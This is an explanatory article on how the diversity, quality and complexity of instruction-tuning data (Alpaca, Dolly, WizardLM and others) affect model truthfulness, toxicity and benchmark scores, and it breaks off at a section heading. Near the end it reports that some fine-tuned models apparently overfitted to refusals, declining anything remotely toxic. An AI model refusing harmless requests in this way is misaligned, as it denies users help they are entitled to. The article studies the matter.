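# How the diversity, quality and complexity of instruction-tuning data affect the reliability of language models

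## What is instruction tuning, and how is its data judged?

Instruction tuning is a stage of training that teaches a language model to carry out requests. Developers collect requests, pair each one with an example of a good answer, and train the model to reproduce the answers. In 2023, several groups publicly released collections of these pairs. Three of them recur in research on what makes the data good: Dolly, which people wrote; Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated; and the data for WizardLM, for which a model rewrote simple requests into harder ones.

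### From text predictor to assistant

Before instruction tuning, the model is a base model, which has been trained on a very large body of text only to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. It continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation. After the line "Name three causes of soil erosion", a base model may list three causes, or it may continue with "Name three ways to prevent it", because exam papers often follow one question with another. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic mismatch between predicting the next token and following an instruction.

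Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts, reduces the mismatch. Instruction tuning is SFT on examples that each contain an instruction. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) say it needs a base model that already holds a great deal of knowledge and a dataset varied enough to represent what users will ask for. A typical example has two or three parts.

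| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Rewrite the sentence in the past tense. |
| Input (optional) | The committee meets on Tuesday and publishes its minutes. |
| Answer | The committee met on Tuesday and published its minutes. |

Many examples have no input, since a request such as "What is the capital of Australia?" is complete by itself. The answer is the label, meaning the output treated as correct. Software joins the parts into one sequence and adds markers for the start of the request and the start and end of the answer. The model learns to stop by training on the end marker.

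Training then adjusts the model to lower a number called the loss. In the standard form, which Wang and colleagues use, only the tokens of the answer count:

$$L = -\sum_{j} m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

$t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to that token. The mask $m_j$ is 1 for tokens of the answer and 0 for tokens of the request. Chatterjee and colleagues write the same loss as an average, dividing the sum by the number of answer tokens.

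Take the question about Australia, with the label "It is Canberra". The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Probability | −log p | Mask | Adds to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (in the question) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 | 0 |
| It | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Canberra | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1 | 1.39 |
| end marker | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 |

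The sum is 2.41, or 0.60 per answer token. The model gave "Australia" a very low probability, but the mask removes that token from the sum. The question still affects the loss because every answer token's probability depends on it. More than half of the loss comes from "Canberra". If training raises that token's probability to 0.50, the sum falls to 1.71 and the average to 0.43. At each position, the model predicts from the label's earlier tokens, even where it would have generated different ones.

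Suppose the label is wrong and reads "It is Sydney". Sydney is a common mistake, so the model might already give it a probability of 0.60. With the other values unchanged, the sum is 1.53 and the average 0.38, which is lower than for the true answer. Training will raise the probability of "Sydney" further. The formula doesn't measure whether a label is true, so any correctness the model gains at this stage has to come from the labels or from what the base model has already learned.

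By convention, most instruction tuning uses the mask, which gives the request a weight of 0 and the answer a weight of 1. Chatterjee and colleagues make both weights adjustable and report that the usual setting is rarely the best.

### Diversity, quality and complexity

Diversity is a property of a whole collection. It covers the range of tasks (summarising, translating, writing code), topics and formats. A format is a way of presenting a task, such as giving the instruction alone or with worked examples. A collection can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. For example, ten thousand trivia questions, each on a different topic, all present the same task in the same format.

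Quality is how well an answer meets its request. It depends mainly on correctness, but also on completeness and style. An answer that lists two causes when three were requested is incomplete, even if both are correct. Style covers clarity, tone, layout and length. An answer can be strong in one of these components and weak in another. For example, a fluent, well-organised paragraph can contain a false date, and a reader or scoring program that focuses mostly on style will rate it highly.

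Complexity is a property of the request. It grows with the number of constraints ("in under fifty words, without jargon"), linked subtasks, and reasoning steps needed to answer. A compound instruction is a single request with several constraints or linked subtasks. Length is a poor guide to complexity, because "translate this" followed by ten pages of text is long but simple.

A collection can vary in task, topic and format and still have only false labels. For example, its labels might say that 17 times 6 is 112, that the French word *chat* means "dog" and that water boils at 90 °C at sea level. Answers to complex requests can also be wrong. A user might ask for an explanation of a lunar eclipse for a ten-year-old, in three bullet points of at most fifteen words, with a question at the end. An answer can meet all of those demands and still say that the Moon passes between the Sun and the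 Earth, which describes a solar eclipse. Conversely, a set of ten thousand two-digit additions can have excellent labels but hardly any variety and almost no complexity.

In real collections, diversity, quality and complexity tend to be correlated, so their effects are hard to separate. Whoever writes the answers makes more mistakes on harder requests, and a broader range of topics takes them further from what they know. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) treats quality and coverage separately on the grounds that they matter for different tests.

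### What a trustworthy model does

A trustworthy model needs to perform well on held-out tasks, which are tasks absent from its training data, because users will make requests that nobody anticipated. Its factual statements are accurate, and when it lacks the knowledge to answer, it says so instead of producing a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. It also refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. For example, it should decline to help poison a neighbour's dog but explain which foods are poisonous to dogs.

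A model can easily meet some of these demands by failing others. One that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, and one that refuses every request never helps anyone do harm. A score on one behaviour therefore means little without scores on the others, and each of the common tests covers only some of them.

### Five common tests

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, an exam of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Some of the questions come from practice material for real exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

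The result measures knowledge, most of it acquired before instruction tuning. It doesn't measure honesty, because the test has no "I don't know" option. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%, and the score doesn't separate the lucky guesses from the knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues examined confidence separately and found that GPT-3's differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

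*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) comes closer to measuring honesty, though within a narrow field. It contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. A model trained on human text may have learned these misconceptions along with the facts. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore rate informativeness separately.

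Many later users run only the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability the model puts on the listed true answers and doesn't require it to write anything. *SALUTE* (2026), a project that adapts language models to the defence domain, still uses this version as a general check. Neither version tests facts that a model may not know but that aren't the subject of a popular misconception, such as the birth year of a minor composer. A model can therefore do well on TruthfulQA and still freely invent such details.

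Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) created *ToxiGen* to train programs that detect hate speech. They had GPT-3 generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic and half benign. About 98% contain no slurs or swearwords, because the aim was to capture hate that keyword filters miss. Wang and colleagues use the material to test language models instead. They prompt a model to produce hateful language about the groups and measure how much of the output is toxic. A low figure means that the model does not readily produce this kind of text. The test does not cover other problems, such as giving instructions for making weapons or refusing requests needlessly, and a model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score.

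AlpacaEval measures preference on 805 instructions. For each one, a judge model (a model used to score or compare answers) estimates whether the tested model's answer is better than a baseline model's. The average of these estimates is the win rate. The baseline has changed from OpenAI's Davinci-003 to GPT-4 Turbo, so win rates from different versions are not comparable.

The judge tends to prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested one version of GPT-4, changing only an instruction about how detailed its answers should be. Its win rate was 22.9% when the answers were concise and 64.3% when they were verbose. They corrected for this by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then setting the length difference to zero. This narrowed the range to between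 41.9% and 51.6% and brought the ranking of models closer to one based on votes by human users.

Some of the problem remained after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports corrected win rates between 23% and 29% for a single model told to write at different lengths. Controlling for length also doesn't make the judge check facts, so a persuasive but incorrect answer can still win.

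IFEval uses short programs instead of a judge to check responses. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three constraints that a program can verify. *SEIF* (2026) gives a minimum of 400 words and a keyword that must appear exactly three times as typical examples. Evaluators report the share of constraints satisfied and the share of prompts with all constraints satisfied. Each measure has a strict version and a looser one that allows minor deviations such as an extra opening line. The scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they cover only the simplest kind of complexity. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) also points out that they don't measure how well the model does the main task. A model asked for a 400-word recipe could write 400 words of nonsense and pass.

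### Which tests are still informative in 2026

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest yet observed and no longer separate those models reliably. Their index is $S = \exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the estimated standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means the top models are indistinguishable by score. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

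TruthfulQA scored 0.55 on the index, in the moderate band. The top five models were 6.7 points apart, with a standard error of 8.6 points. That error is large by design, because the formula uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Other choices moved most benchmarks into a different band but left their order much the same, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for judging one on its own. TruthfulQA can probably still separate strong models to some extent.

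The best models have little room left to improve on MMLU. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) found no published MMLU score for any of the four frontier models they surveyed. The best Indian model scored 90.6%, slightly above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for human experts. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, separated that model (81.7%) from Claude Opus 5 (91.6%), though the second score suggests that models will soon have little room to improve on MMLU-Pro too.

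IFEval has become less useful for a different reason. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, note that it uses only 25 constraint templates and that models with as few as two billion parameters were already scoring above 80%. When they tested leading models of the time on 58 new kinds of constraint, the models scored below 50%. A high IFEval score may therefore reflect practice on familiar constraints more than a general ability to follow constraints.

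AlpacaEval and ToxiGen were not among the 60 benchmarks. AlpacaEval's GPT-4 Turbo baseline dates from 2023, and beating it is no longer much of an achievement for a frontier model. ToxiGen is probably more useful for detecting problems caused by fine-tuning than for ranking models, since a rise in toxic output after fine-tuning is a warning whatever other models score.

Most experiments on instruction data use models much smaller than the strongest ones, often with seven or thirteen billion parameters, and these still score well below the maximum on the older tests. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) still uses IFEval, rather than a judge model, to compare small tuned models. Gaps in what the tests cover are a greater worry for such comparisons. None of the five tests counts refusals of harmless requests, and only TruthfulQA gives any credit for admitting ignorance, so experiments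 on those two behaviours need their own measures.

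## How were Alpaca, Dolly and WizardLM's data made?

Alpaca adapts an earlier method, Self-Instruct, in which a model writes its own training examples. Databricks, an enterprise software company, created Dolly because OpenAI's terms made Alpaca unsuitable for commercial use. WizardLM's data began as rewritten versions of Alpaca's instructions. None of the three teams describes systematically checking whether the answers were true.

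### Self-Instruct

Writing examples by hand is expensive, and people tend to write the same popular kinds of task. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tried to get most of the work out of a model instead. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one example of carrying it out. GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, produced the rest in a loop:

1. The software draws eight instructions from a pool, six by people and two that the model generated earlier, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
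2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. GPT-3 writes an input and then an answer. For classification tasks it writes the answer first and then an input to fit, because the usual order gave lopsided data. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for example, it mostly produced grammatical sentences.
4. Filters remove unsuitable examples, and the remaining tasks join the pool.

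The main filter compares wording. It uses ROUGE-L, which in its balanced form is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

Here $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the numbers of words in two instructions, and LCS is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the moon", that series has five words, so the score is 10/13, or 0.77. A new instruction must score below 0.7 against everything in the pool, so if the first of these is already there, the filter rejects the second. "Name three causes of soil erosion" and "Give three reasons why soil erodes" share only "three" and "soil" and score 0.33, so the filter keeps both, although the task is the same. The filter guarantees varied wording, which is only a rough proxy for varied tasks.

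Other filters drop instructions that mention images or graphs, instructions that are very long or very short, and answers that repeat the input. Another removes examples that pair the same input with different answers. This is the closest the method comes to checking correctness, but it can't catch a wrong answer to an input that appears only once.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One author then checked 200 of the examples by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them and the input suited it in 79%, but the answer was correct and acceptable in only 58%. All three parts were valid in 54%. Given sampling error alone, the true share of acceptable answers could be anywhere from about 51% to 65%, and the 58% figure also depends on one person's judgement.

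Wang, Kordi and colleagues thought this noise tolerable because most of the faulty examples were partly correct or at least had the right format. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to teach a model what an answer looks like, but it is much weaker when factual accuracy matters, because training raises the probability of a false label just as it does for a true one.

### Alpaca

A Stanford University team released Alpaca in March 2023. As Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues explain in *Alpaca*, they kept the 175 seed tasks but replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model that already followed instructions. According to the team's notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Stanford Alpaca*, they cut costs by asking for twenty tasks at a time and generating one example per instruction instead of two or three. They also stopped treating classification tasks separately, which removed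 the safeguard against lopsided inputs.

For each request, Stanford Alpaca's generation code picks three seed tasks at random, prints them in full as the first items of a numbered list, and has the model continue from item four. The model writes each new task's instruction, input and answer together. The code never adds generated tasks to later prompts, whereas Self-Instruct mixed human-written and generated tasks in its prompts. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023), a study of errors in instruction data, incorrectly describes Alpaca's prompts as mixing the two.

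The program then discards an instruction if any of these is true:

- it has three words or fewer, or more than 150;
- it contains one of 18 terms such as "image", "map" or "video";
- it opens with "Write a program", with punctuation or with a character outside the basic English set;
- its ROUGE-L score against a seed or an instruction already kept is above 0.7.

All of these tests concern the instruction. The answer only has to follow its heading in the list, and it can even be blank.

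The process yielded 52,002 examples for less than $500, and about 40% of them include an input. According to the Stanford Alpaca team's datasheet, *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, some of the instructions may have no good response, and the team has no plan to correct errors. The examples were also less varied than the prompt was meant to produce. *Long Is More for Alignment*, a 2024 paper on choosing training examples, calls the collection "heavily US-centric".

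### How much of Alpaca is faulty?

A different and stronger model wrote Alpaca's answers, so the audit of Self-Instruct doesn't apply to them. For *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), seventeen language professionals with an average of 11 years' experience reviewed a sample of 6,000 Alpaca examples. They set 1,088 aside and found deficiencies in 46.8% of the rest, or about 2,300.

The reviewers used nine criteria, including safety, correctness, richness of detail and whether an answer was warm and engaging. A correct but terse answer could count as deficient, so 46.8% is not the rate of false answers. The share of answers with factual errors is presumably well below that, though the figure doesn't show by how much. The review took 129 person-days. Reviewing the whole collection at that pace would take about 1,100, which makes it easier to understand why a team that had spent under $500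 on generating the data did not check it by hand.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues examined the kinds of fault in Alpaca. They took 300 examples that were missing from a later, cleaned version and paired each with the most similar example in that version. Three annotators compared the examples without knowing which was which, and discussed every pair. In 146 pairs, they agreed that one example was clearly worse because it contained an error.

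| Main fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| Noise, such as a leftover placeholder or an answer that repeats the instruction | 77 |
| Needs images, web access or another capability that a text-only model lacks | 29 |
| Factual or mathematical error | 14 |
| Otherwise incorrect answer | 13 |
| Too little information to do the task | 13 |

Volunteers had already removed or changed these 300 examples, so 146 out of 300 is not an error rate for Alpaca as a whole. The breakdown of the faults is more useful. Just over half are untidiness. The mathematical errors include a label that gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4. Its sum of 34 is correct, but the division is wrong, and the mean should be 6.8. A simple program can find a blank answer, but finding this error takes a calculation.

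The 29 examples that need other capabilities may harm a model's honesty more than the arithmetic examples do. One asks for a summary of a *New York Times* article but supplies only a web address, and the label is an invented summary. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* lists such inventions first among the problems that volunteers fixed. ATYUN's copy of the card, *alpaca-cleaned*, includes a similar example in which the input is a BBC link and the label is a confident account of protests in Belarus. These examples train a model to describe documents it was not given, when the correct response was to point out that the article was missing.

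"Cleaned Alpaca" refers to two different versions of the dataset. For the first, volunteers corrected the original examples by hand and with simple rules. On 8 April 2023, according to *Cleaned Alpaca Dataset*, they replaced about 50,000 examples they had not yet curated with data from GPT-4. Most of the later version therefore comes from a different teacher model (a model whose outputs become the labels), and the volunteers had not checked each example. GPT-4 also writes longer answers. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues give an average answer length of 64.6 for Alpaca and 161.8 for a version in which GPT-4 answered the same instructions. So correctness is only one possible reason why a model might do better after training on the later version.

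### Dolly

Databricks trained its first Dolly model, introduced in March 2023, on Alpaca's examples (*Hello Dolly*, 2023). People immediately asked whether they could use the model commercially. *Free Dolly* (2023) explains that they probably could not, because OpenAI's terms are meant to stop anyone from using its models' output to build a competitor. Databricks therefore had its own staff write a new dataset, databricks-dolly-15k, and trained Dolly 2.0 on it. Researchers who refer to the Dolly dataset mean databricks-dolly-15k.

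More than 5,000 Databricks employees produced about 15,000 pairs in March and April 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) describes the exercise as a contest. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi calls the process "gamified" and says staff also adjusted one another's examples.

Databricks asked contributors for eight kinds of example. Seven came from OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an earlier instruction-tuned model: brainstorming, classification, open questions (answered from general knowledge), closed questions (answered from a supplied passage), creative writing, information extraction and summarising. The eighth was free-form. The only website contributors could use was Wikipedia, and only for some categories, where they copied in a passage as reference text. Databricks explicitly told them not to use generative AI.

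Halfway through, Databricks let employees answer their colleagues' questions as well. It told them to rephrase the question and to choose only those they could reasonably expect to answer correctly. The second instruction probably helped, but it relied on employees knowing the limits of their own knowledge. Databricks kept the guidelines short so that more employees would finish, "possibly at the cost of rigorous compliance", and the dataset's documentation includes the warning "Caveat emptor".

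Databricks also warns that the data "may contain typos and factual errors" and may reflect biases in Wikipedia, but it gives no error rate. After release, it removed entries in which the answer was identical to the instruction. Ghodsi said the staff who wrote the data worked in 40 countries and many different jobs, but most were men at a technology company, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". Dolly's eight categories cover a range of tasks, but its topics depend on what those employees knew and cared about.

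### WizardLM

Evol-Instruct, the procedure used to make WizardLM's data, starts from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and has a model make them harder. According to *WizardLM* (2023), people write too few difficult instructions because the work is tiring and few annotators are experts. The team used the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT for every step.

In each round, the software picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for each instruction. Five make the instruction more complex, and one produces a new instruction to broaden the collection. The table shows each prompt applied to the same simple request, with rewrites invented for illustration.

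| Operation | What the prompt asks for | "Suggest a recipe for lentil soup" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | One more requirement | Suggest a recipe for lentil soup that takes under 30 minutes and contains no onion or garlic. |
| Deepen | A wider or more searching question | Suggest a recipe for lentil soup and explain how the choice of lentil affects its texture and cooking time. |
| Make concrete | Specific concepts in place of general ones | Suggest a recipe for Turkish red lentil soup with dried mint and Aleppo pepper, for four people. |
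| Add reasoning steps | An explicit need for several steps | Suggest a recipe for lentil soup for four people, then scale it to eleven and show each calculation. |
| Complicate the input | Data or code to work from | Using this JSON list of what is in my kitchen, suggest a recipe for lentil soup: `{"lentils_g": 300, "carrots": 2}` |
| Broaden | A new, rarer request in the same field, of similar length and difficulty | Suggest a recipe for fermented beetroot kvass. |

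The first four prompts limit each rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words, because the team thought that a set full of extremely complex instructions would harm the trained model's ability to generalise. Complexity builds up over four rounds instead. If the soup request gained constraints in the first round and reasoning steps in the second, it might read: "Suggest a recipe for lentil soup that takes under 30 minutes and contains no onion or garlic. Give quantities for four people, then scale them to eleven and show each calculation."

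ChatGPT then answers the new instruction, and the software rejects the rewrite in four situations:

1. The rewrite adds nothing. ChatGPT compares the old and new instructions and judges whether they have the same constraints and the same depth and breadth.
2. The answer contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which the team took as a sign that ChatGPT had struggled.
3. The answer consists only of punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").
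4. The rewrite has copied phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

A rejected instruction returns to the pool in its old form for another attempt in the next round.

None of the four rules checks whether an answer is factually correct. If the soup recipe needs 250 g of lentils for four people, eleven people need 687.5 g, but an answer that says 650 g would pass all four. The "sorry" rule could even favour made-up answers. If a rewritten instruction asks about a treaty that never existed, the rule rejects "Sorry, I can't find any record of that treaty" but not 200 fluent words about the treaty's terms. It also removes short, apologetic refusals, whatever the request was.

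Four rounds brought the collection to 250,000 instructions. If that total includes the 52,000 originals, the rules removed only about one rewrite in twenty, since four successful rewrites of every original would have brought the total to 260,000. The procedure took 624,000 requests to ChatGPT, three per instruction per round. *Long Is More for Alignment* gives 624,000 as the number of instruction–answer pairs, apparently by mistake.

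The team trained on 70,000 examples from the full set, to match the number of conversations used for Vicuna, a rival model. The instructions that ChatGPT rated for difficulty on a ten-point scale became harder with each round, but these ratings don't measure how well ChatGPT answered them. Because ChatGPT wrote new answers, Alpaca's false labels did not carry over, but its defective instructions could. For example, if an instruction asks for a summary of an article that isn't provided, adding a word limit doesn't make it any easier to answer honestly.

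### The collections compared

Other kinds of instruction data were available in 2023. Flan 2022, which Wang and colleagues call Flan V2, uses human-written templates to convert existing research datasets into instructions. Open Assistant consists of conversations that a crowd of contributors wrote and annotated. ShareGPT contains chatbot conversations that users chose to make public.

The lengths below are averages from *How Far Can Camels Go?*, which does not cover WizardLM. They are probably in tokens, since Self-Instruct's answers average 29.3 in that paper but 18.9 when counted in words.

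| Collection | Instructions from | Answers from | Examples | Prompt / answer length | Format | Checks on answers | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from 175 seeds | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 27.8 / 64.6 | Single requests, 40% with an input | None for correctness | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Dolly | Databricks staff | Databricks staff | 15,011 | 118.1 / 91.3 | Single requests in eight categories, some with a passage | Informal edits by colleagues | CC BY-SA 3.0 |
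| WizardLM | ChatGPT, from Alpaca | ChatGPT | 250,000 (70,000 used) | No figure | Single requests, some with code or data | Rules for failed answers, none for facts | Public, but OpenAI's terms restrict use |
| Flan 2022 | Research datasets and human templates | Research datasets | 100,000 (sample) | 355.7 / 31.2 | Many language tasks, some with written reasoning | Those of the source datasets | Apache 2.0, parts may differ |
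| Open Assistant | Crowd contributors | Crowd contributors | 34,795 | 34.8 / 212.5 | Conversations in many languages | Crowd annotation | Apache 2.0 |
| ShareGPT | Chatbot users | Various models | 168,864 | 71.0 / 357.8 | Conversations, 3.2 exchanges on average | None beyond users' choice to share | Apache 2.0 |

The last column simplifies the licences. Alpaca's project notes and datasheet list different licences, and the restriction in OpenAI's terms applies whichever is correct. Of the three main collections, only Dolly is clearly open to commercial use, which Databricks allows as long as users give credit and share adaptations on the same terms.

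The number of examples in a collection is also a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it. A Flan example typically has a long passage and a very short answer. ShareGPT's answers are more than ten times as long, and each example contains 3.2 of them on average. Because the loss is usually computed only on answer tokens, 100,000 Flan examples contain about as many target tokens as 2,700 ShareGPT examples. Dolly's prompts are long because staff pasted in Wikipedia passages.

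Flan's answers come from datasets that researchers built with known labels, but converting those datasets into instructions can introduce errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues examined Super-NaturalInstructions, a similar collection that overlaps heavily with Flan, by comparing its tasks before and after a final round of peer review. Reviewers had changed answers in 455 of 1,613 tasks. In 17 of those, the annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples had been wrong, for instance because the "yes" and "no" labels were swapped. Errors of this type affect a whole task. An error in Alpaca usually affects a single example, so it is harder to find but does less damage on its own.

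### Later collections

Developers soon began to pool these sources. For their first Tülu models, Wang and colleagues joined seven collections end to end: Flan, a set of written reasoning, Dolly, Open Assistant, ShareGPT, Alpaca's instructions with GPT-4's answers, and a programming version of Alpaca. Pooling widens the range of tasks and formats but doesn't correct the answers, so the mixture keeps the faults of each source.

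A more recent approach is to add data based on a model's mistakes. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025), the technical report on the Infinity Instruct Subject collection, describes this as a supplement to the collection's other data. The developers first fine-tune a model and give it diagnostic questions that have reference answers. A stronger model compares each response with the reference, lists what the first model got wrong or did not know, and then writes new instructions that target those weaknesses. Evol-Instruct, by contrast, makes a request harder whether or not the model being trained already handles it well.

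This adds a comparison with reference answers, which Alpaca and WizardLM lacked, but it is meant to find gaps in the model, not errors in the data. The references have to be right. If one gave the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4, as Alpaca's label does, a model that correctly answered 6.8 could be given extra exercises on averages.

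## How do models trained on these collections differ?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on twelve instruction collections and gave the resulting models the same tests. No collection was best on every test. With one exception, the MMLU scores were within about eight points of each other, but scores for truthfulness, toxicity and the judge's preferences varied by tens of points. Researchers studying newer base models have also found large differences between collections, though the ranking depends partly on the base model and the training settings.

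### One base model, twelve collections

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models, which Meta released in 2023, and made their fullest comparison with the 13-billion-parameter version. They went through each collection twice and updated all of the model's parameters. Besides the tests described earlier, they used GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming problems, with ten attempts at each) and TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages about a passage in the prompt).

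In the table, GPT4-Alpaca combines Alpaca's instructions with GPT-4's answers. Tülu is the mixture of seven collections described earlier. The human-written mixture uses four of them: Flan 2022, the set of written reasoning, Dolly and Open Assistant. The TruthfulQA column gives the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative.

| Training data (13B) | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | TyDiQA | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | Toxic output (lower is better) |
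|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | 43.2 | – | 26.2 | 82.6 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 31.1 | 21.9 | 39.8 | 58.1 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 31.0 | 46.5 | 13.7 | 32.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 23.5 | 63.1 | 56.7 | 1.2 |
| Flan 2022 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 47.2 | 3.2 | 33.4 | 61.4 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 58.1 | 48.6 | 5.2 |
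| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 30.5 | 70.5 | 60.0 | 2.5 |
| Human-written mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 47.0 | 35.0 | 32.1 | 76.9 |
| Tülu | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 45.6 | 56.5 | 41.6 | 0.1 |

The paper gives two TruthfulQA scores for the untuned model, 23.6 and 26.2. Only 26.2 fits the paper's detailed figures, because if 95.1% of answers are informative and 30.8% are truthful, at least 25.9% must be both.

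The models trained on Alpaca and Dolly score about the same on MMLU. Dolly's 0.6-point lead is about one standard error, and Alpaca leads by 46.9 to 45.1 when the prompt includes five worked examples. The Alpaca model did better on truthfulness, toxicity and AlpacaEval. One reason may be that text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's answers, was already an instruction-following model, so the answers reflected some of its tendencies. Text-davinci-003 was also the AlpacaEval baseline in this study, so a perfect copy of it would win about half the time, while the Alpaca model won 21.9% of the time.

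Toxicity rates vary widely around the averages. The 7B Dolly model produced toxic text for 1.2% of the prompts about Native Americans, while the 13B Dolly model did so for 97.2%. Each group had 500 prompts, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. Alpaca's advantage over Dolly appears at both model sizes, but it is 9 points at 7B and 21 at 13B, so how large it is remains uncertain.

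On TyDiQA, Dolly leads by 15 points and Alpaca falls well below the base model. Wang and colleagues suggest that models forgot some of their multilingual ability because most collections contain little text in languages other than English. Answer length may matter as much. TyDiQA's F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference, so extra words lower it. If the reference is "1969", the answer "It happened in July 1969" scores 0.33 out of 1. Dolly includes questions about supplied passages, which are good practice for this test. Open Assistant has conversations in many languages, but its answers are long, and the model trained on it scored only 33.4.

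### The same instructions with a stronger teacher

GPT4-Alpaca uses the same instructions as Alpaca, but GPT-4 wrote the answers instead of text-davinci-003, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the answers. With GPT-4's answers, the trained model's TruthfulQA score rose from 39.8 to 56.7, its toxic output fell from 58.1% to 1.2%, and its AlpacaEval win rate almost tripled. Two collections with the same variety of tasks and the same complexity can therefore produce models that behave very differently.

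It is harder to tell which feature of the answers mattered. GPT-4's answers were probably more accurate, but they were also more cautious and, on average, two and a half times as long. Length could explain much of the gain on AlpacaEval, where the judge tends to prefer longer answers. It is a weaker explanation for the TruthfulQA result, because longer answers have more chances to include a false claim. Caution is a more plausible alternative to accuracy on that benchmark.

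### Hedging and refusal

Wang and colleagues report truthfulness and informativeness separately, so readers can see how much of a gain comes from evasive answers. The table splits each model's answers into three groups, calculated from the percentages the paper reports.

| Training data (13B) | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative | Not truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 4.6 | 69.2 |
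| Dolly | 32.9 | 1.2 | 65.9 |
| Alpaca | 39.8 | 0.1 | 60.1 |
| Tülu | 41.6 | 5.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 56.7 | 12.3 | 31.0 |
| ShareGPT | 60.0 | 8.5 | 31.5 |

The Alpaca model almost never evaded a question, and most of its answers were false. Training on GPT-4's answers raised the share of truthful answers by 29 points. About 12 of those points came from uninformative answers and 17 from informative ones, so caution accounts for a good part of the improvement but not most of it.

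Hedging can also make equally truthful models differ in their combined scores. The 7B and 13B ShareGPT models were both truthful 68.5% of the time, but the 7B model's combined score was 45.3 and the 13B model's was 60.0, because the 7B model gave many more uninformative answers. The 30B model was truthful 81.4% of the time, slightly more often than ChatGPT, but its combined score was only 52.5. A model gets no more credit on the combined measure for answering "I don't know" than for repeating a myth, although the myth is worse for a user who might act on the answer.

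Refusals have a similar effect on toxicity scores. Models trained on GPT4-Alpaca (1.2%) and ShareGPT (2.5%) produced much less toxic output than GPT-4 (10.6%) or ChatGPT (27.7%). Wang and colleagues suspect that their models had overfitted to refusals and declined anything remotely toxic, while OpenAI's models tried to help.

### Mixing collections

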